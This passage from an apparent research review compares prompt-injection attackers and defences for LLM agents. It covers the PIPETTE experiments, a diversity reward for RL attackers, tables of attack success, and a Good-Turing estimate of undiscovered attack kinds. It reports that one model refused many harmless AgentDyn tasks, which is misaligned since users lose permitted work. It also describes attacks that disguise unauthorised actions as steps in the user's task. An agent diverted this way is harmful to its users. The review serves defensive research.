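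The timing of the seven successes suggests that this search was already running out of attacks. The median success came at attempt 96 of 800. If every case had the same small chance of success at each attempt, the successes would be spread fairly evenly and the median would be near 400. A few cases were apparently easy for this attacker and the rest very hard, so doubling its budget might add few successes. Some of the hard cases could still be easy for another attacker.

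Chen and colleagues also examined the successful attacks, including 140 from a separate set of fixed attacks called DTaP. Many presented an unauthorised action as a necessary step in the user's own task. In 75 of the 140, the agent completed both the user's task and the attacker's. A year earlier, Nasr and colleagues had found an attack of this kind against the defence that repeats the user's request. Training had made such attacks much rarer, but attackers didn't need to invent a new kind.

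### More successes without more kinds

In *PIPETTE*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) directly tested whether a more successful attacker gives the defender better training data. They ran two existing reinforcement-learning attackers, RL-Hammer and PISmith, on 560 pairs of user tasks and injected tasks, each for 250 steps against a frozen defender. They then trained new defenders on the successful prompts and tested each on 40 other pairs, using one fixed attack and two searches with about 250 attempts. They repeated the experiment with their own attacker, PIPETTE-Red.

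The last two columns of the table give the success rate of the strongest of the three test attacks after the defender had learned through reinforcement learning or imitation.

| Defender and attacker used in training | Training pairs broken | Successful prompts | After reinforcement learning | After imitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B, RL-Hammer | 33.4% | 4,282 | 27.5% | 15.0% |
| Qwen3 4B, PISmith | 68.8% | 7,132 | 47.5% | 12.5% |
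| Qwen3 4B, PIPETTE-Red | 70.5% | 8,299 | 20.0% | 2.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, RL-Hammer | 25.2% | 1,671 | 25.0% | 15.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, PISmith | 27.3% | 1,783 | 27.5% | 20.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, PIPETTE-Red | 41.1% | 2,112 | 10.0% | 5.0% |

PISmith broke more training pairs than RL-Hammer, but its prompts produced a weaker defender in three of the four comparisons. The evidence for this pattern is weak, because there were only 40 test pairs and the three differences were eight pairs, two pairs and one pair. PIPETTE-Red's advantage is more consistent, since it produced the best defender in all four settings.

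He and colleagues suspected that the older attackers were applying the same few strategies to more tasks. To check, they had a language model describe how each successful prompt diverted the agent from its task. They turned the descriptions into embeddings and used dictionary learning to find a small set of recurring strategies. Another language model then rated, on a scale from 0 to 1, how well those strategies explained unseen attacks from ChatInject, a collection that imitates the formatting of chat messages.

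He et al. recalculated the score every 25 training steps. RL-Hammer levelled off near 0.20 against Qwen and 0.35 against Llama. PISmith's score stagnated or fell after the first two measurements, although it collected thousands of successful prompts against Qwen. PIPETTE-Red later reached about 0.60 against Qwen and 0.77 against Llama.

In PIPETTE-Red, a successful prompt $x$ earns an extra reward of

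$$r_{\text{coverage}}=1-\text{ES}(x),$$

where $\text{ES}(x)$ measures how well the strategies already found explain the prompt. Failed prompts earn nothing extra. The system updates its list of strategies during training and keeps the old ones, so the attacker can't regain the reward by returning to an earlier strategy. Active Attacks achieves a similar effect by training the defender between rounds, while PIPETTE-Red leaves the defender unchanged and makes repetition less rewarding.

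The older attackers therefore plateaued at least partly because they had collapsed. The defender still had weaknesses, and an attacker with a different reward found more of them. But PIPETTE-Red also collected more prompts and sampled them differently, so variety may not explain the whole improvement.

The coverage score doesn't count strategies, either, so an attacker could discover many that have nothing to do with ChatInject without raising its score. Another weakness is that the score can fall, as PISmith's did, even though strategies stay discovered once an attacker has found them. He and colleagues suggest that repeated strategies may crowd out rare ones when the dictionary is rebuilt. They haven't checked the language model's ratings against human judgements.

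PIPETTE makes only one pass, from attack to defence. He et al. note that the finished defender may be so hard to attack that a new attacker would get too few successes to learn from. A second round could then look like a true plateau even if serious weaknesses remained. They leave the second round to future work.

### Current robustness figures

The next table shows recent results for prompt injection. The tests differ too much for a ranking, and OpenAI and Anthropic have since released newer models than those listed.

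| Defender | Attacks | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | GPT-Red in held-out scenarios, average over attempts | below 4% |
| GPT-5.6 | Held-out attacks and settings | 11% to just under 50% |
| GPT-5.5 | DTaP, fixed attacks | 20.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | DTaP, fixed attacks | 8.1% |
| Qwen3.6-27B with SecPO | DTaP, fixed attacks | 7.6% |
| Qwen3.6-27B with SecPO | AgentDojo, up to 800 attempts per case | 8.8% |
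| Qwen3.6-27B with PIPETTE | AgentDojo, up to 248 attempts per case | 5% |
| GPT-OSS-20B with PIPETTE | AgentDojo, up to 248 attempts per case | 10% |

The three DTaP results come from three different agent programs, and the program can affect the attack's success as much as the model does. The two defended Qwen models faced the same type of search on AgentDojo, but SecPO's attacker was Gemini 2.5 Pro with 800 attempts, while PIPETTE's was a model with 4 billion weights and 248 attempts. PIPETTE's 5% is also only two successes in 40 cases, so the table doesn't show which defence is stronger.

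Over-refusal further complicates the comparison. In AgentDyn, a test in which an agent has to change its plans as it learns more, Chen and colleagues found that Claude Opus 5.0 completed 70.0% of the harmless tasks and GPT-5.5 completed 83.3%. They attribute much of Opus's shortfall to excessive refusals. They also point out that the undefended Qwen model did better than Opus, at 71.7%, but the difference is one task out of 60.

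### Do the kinds of attack run out?

The published curves suggest that attackers usually keep finding successful prompts but find new kinds of attack far more slowly. They usually find more prompts with a larger budget or an attack designed for the defence, although good training can make these prompts much rarer and harder to find, as SecPO and GPT-5.6 show. Several of the strongest results came from new forms of familiar attacks.

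Adversarial training has also been tested in Go, where there is no unreliable judge and no penalty for over-refusal. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng and colleagues alternated between training adversaries to beat KataGo, a superhuman Go program, and training KataGo to resist them. The final version withstood the earlier adversaries but lost to a newly trained one. Most of the reliable new attacks, like the old ones, exploited KataGo's misjudgement of stones arranged in a ring, so it had learned to resist particular versions of the attack without correcting the underlying mistake.

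The same thing may be happening in language models. If so, a loop can keep producing successful attacks for a long time while the number of kinds of attack barely changes, and the defender needs to learn something more general. GPT-Red's late discoveries show that new kinds sometimes appear, at least when a capable attacker faces many defenders and has a lot of compute.

Most of the levelling off in smaller systems doesn't show that there are no new kinds of attack left to find. PIPETTE-Red found more kinds in the same setting where two other attackers had stalled. The diversity plateau in Active Attacks may not be a true plateau either. The convergence in Digital Red Queen and the falling exploitability curve of the Gamified Red Teaming Solver concern how well strategies perform, not how varied they are.

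A developer could measure the growth in kinds more directly by recording how many new ones each round adds, with a fresh attacker and the same budget every time. A method that I. J. Good published in 1953, and credited to Alan Turing, would help with the interpretation. If a sample contains $n$ successful attacks and $f_1$ kinds that occur exactly once, the chance that the next success belongs to an unseen kind is about

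$$\frac{f_1}{n}.$$

If a sample has 1,000 successful attacks and two kinds of attack occur only once each, the estimate is 0.2%. The estimate depends on how finely the developer divides attacks into kinds, and it applies only to the attacker that produced the sample. A collapsed attacker would give an estimate close to zero even if many other kinds of attack still worked.
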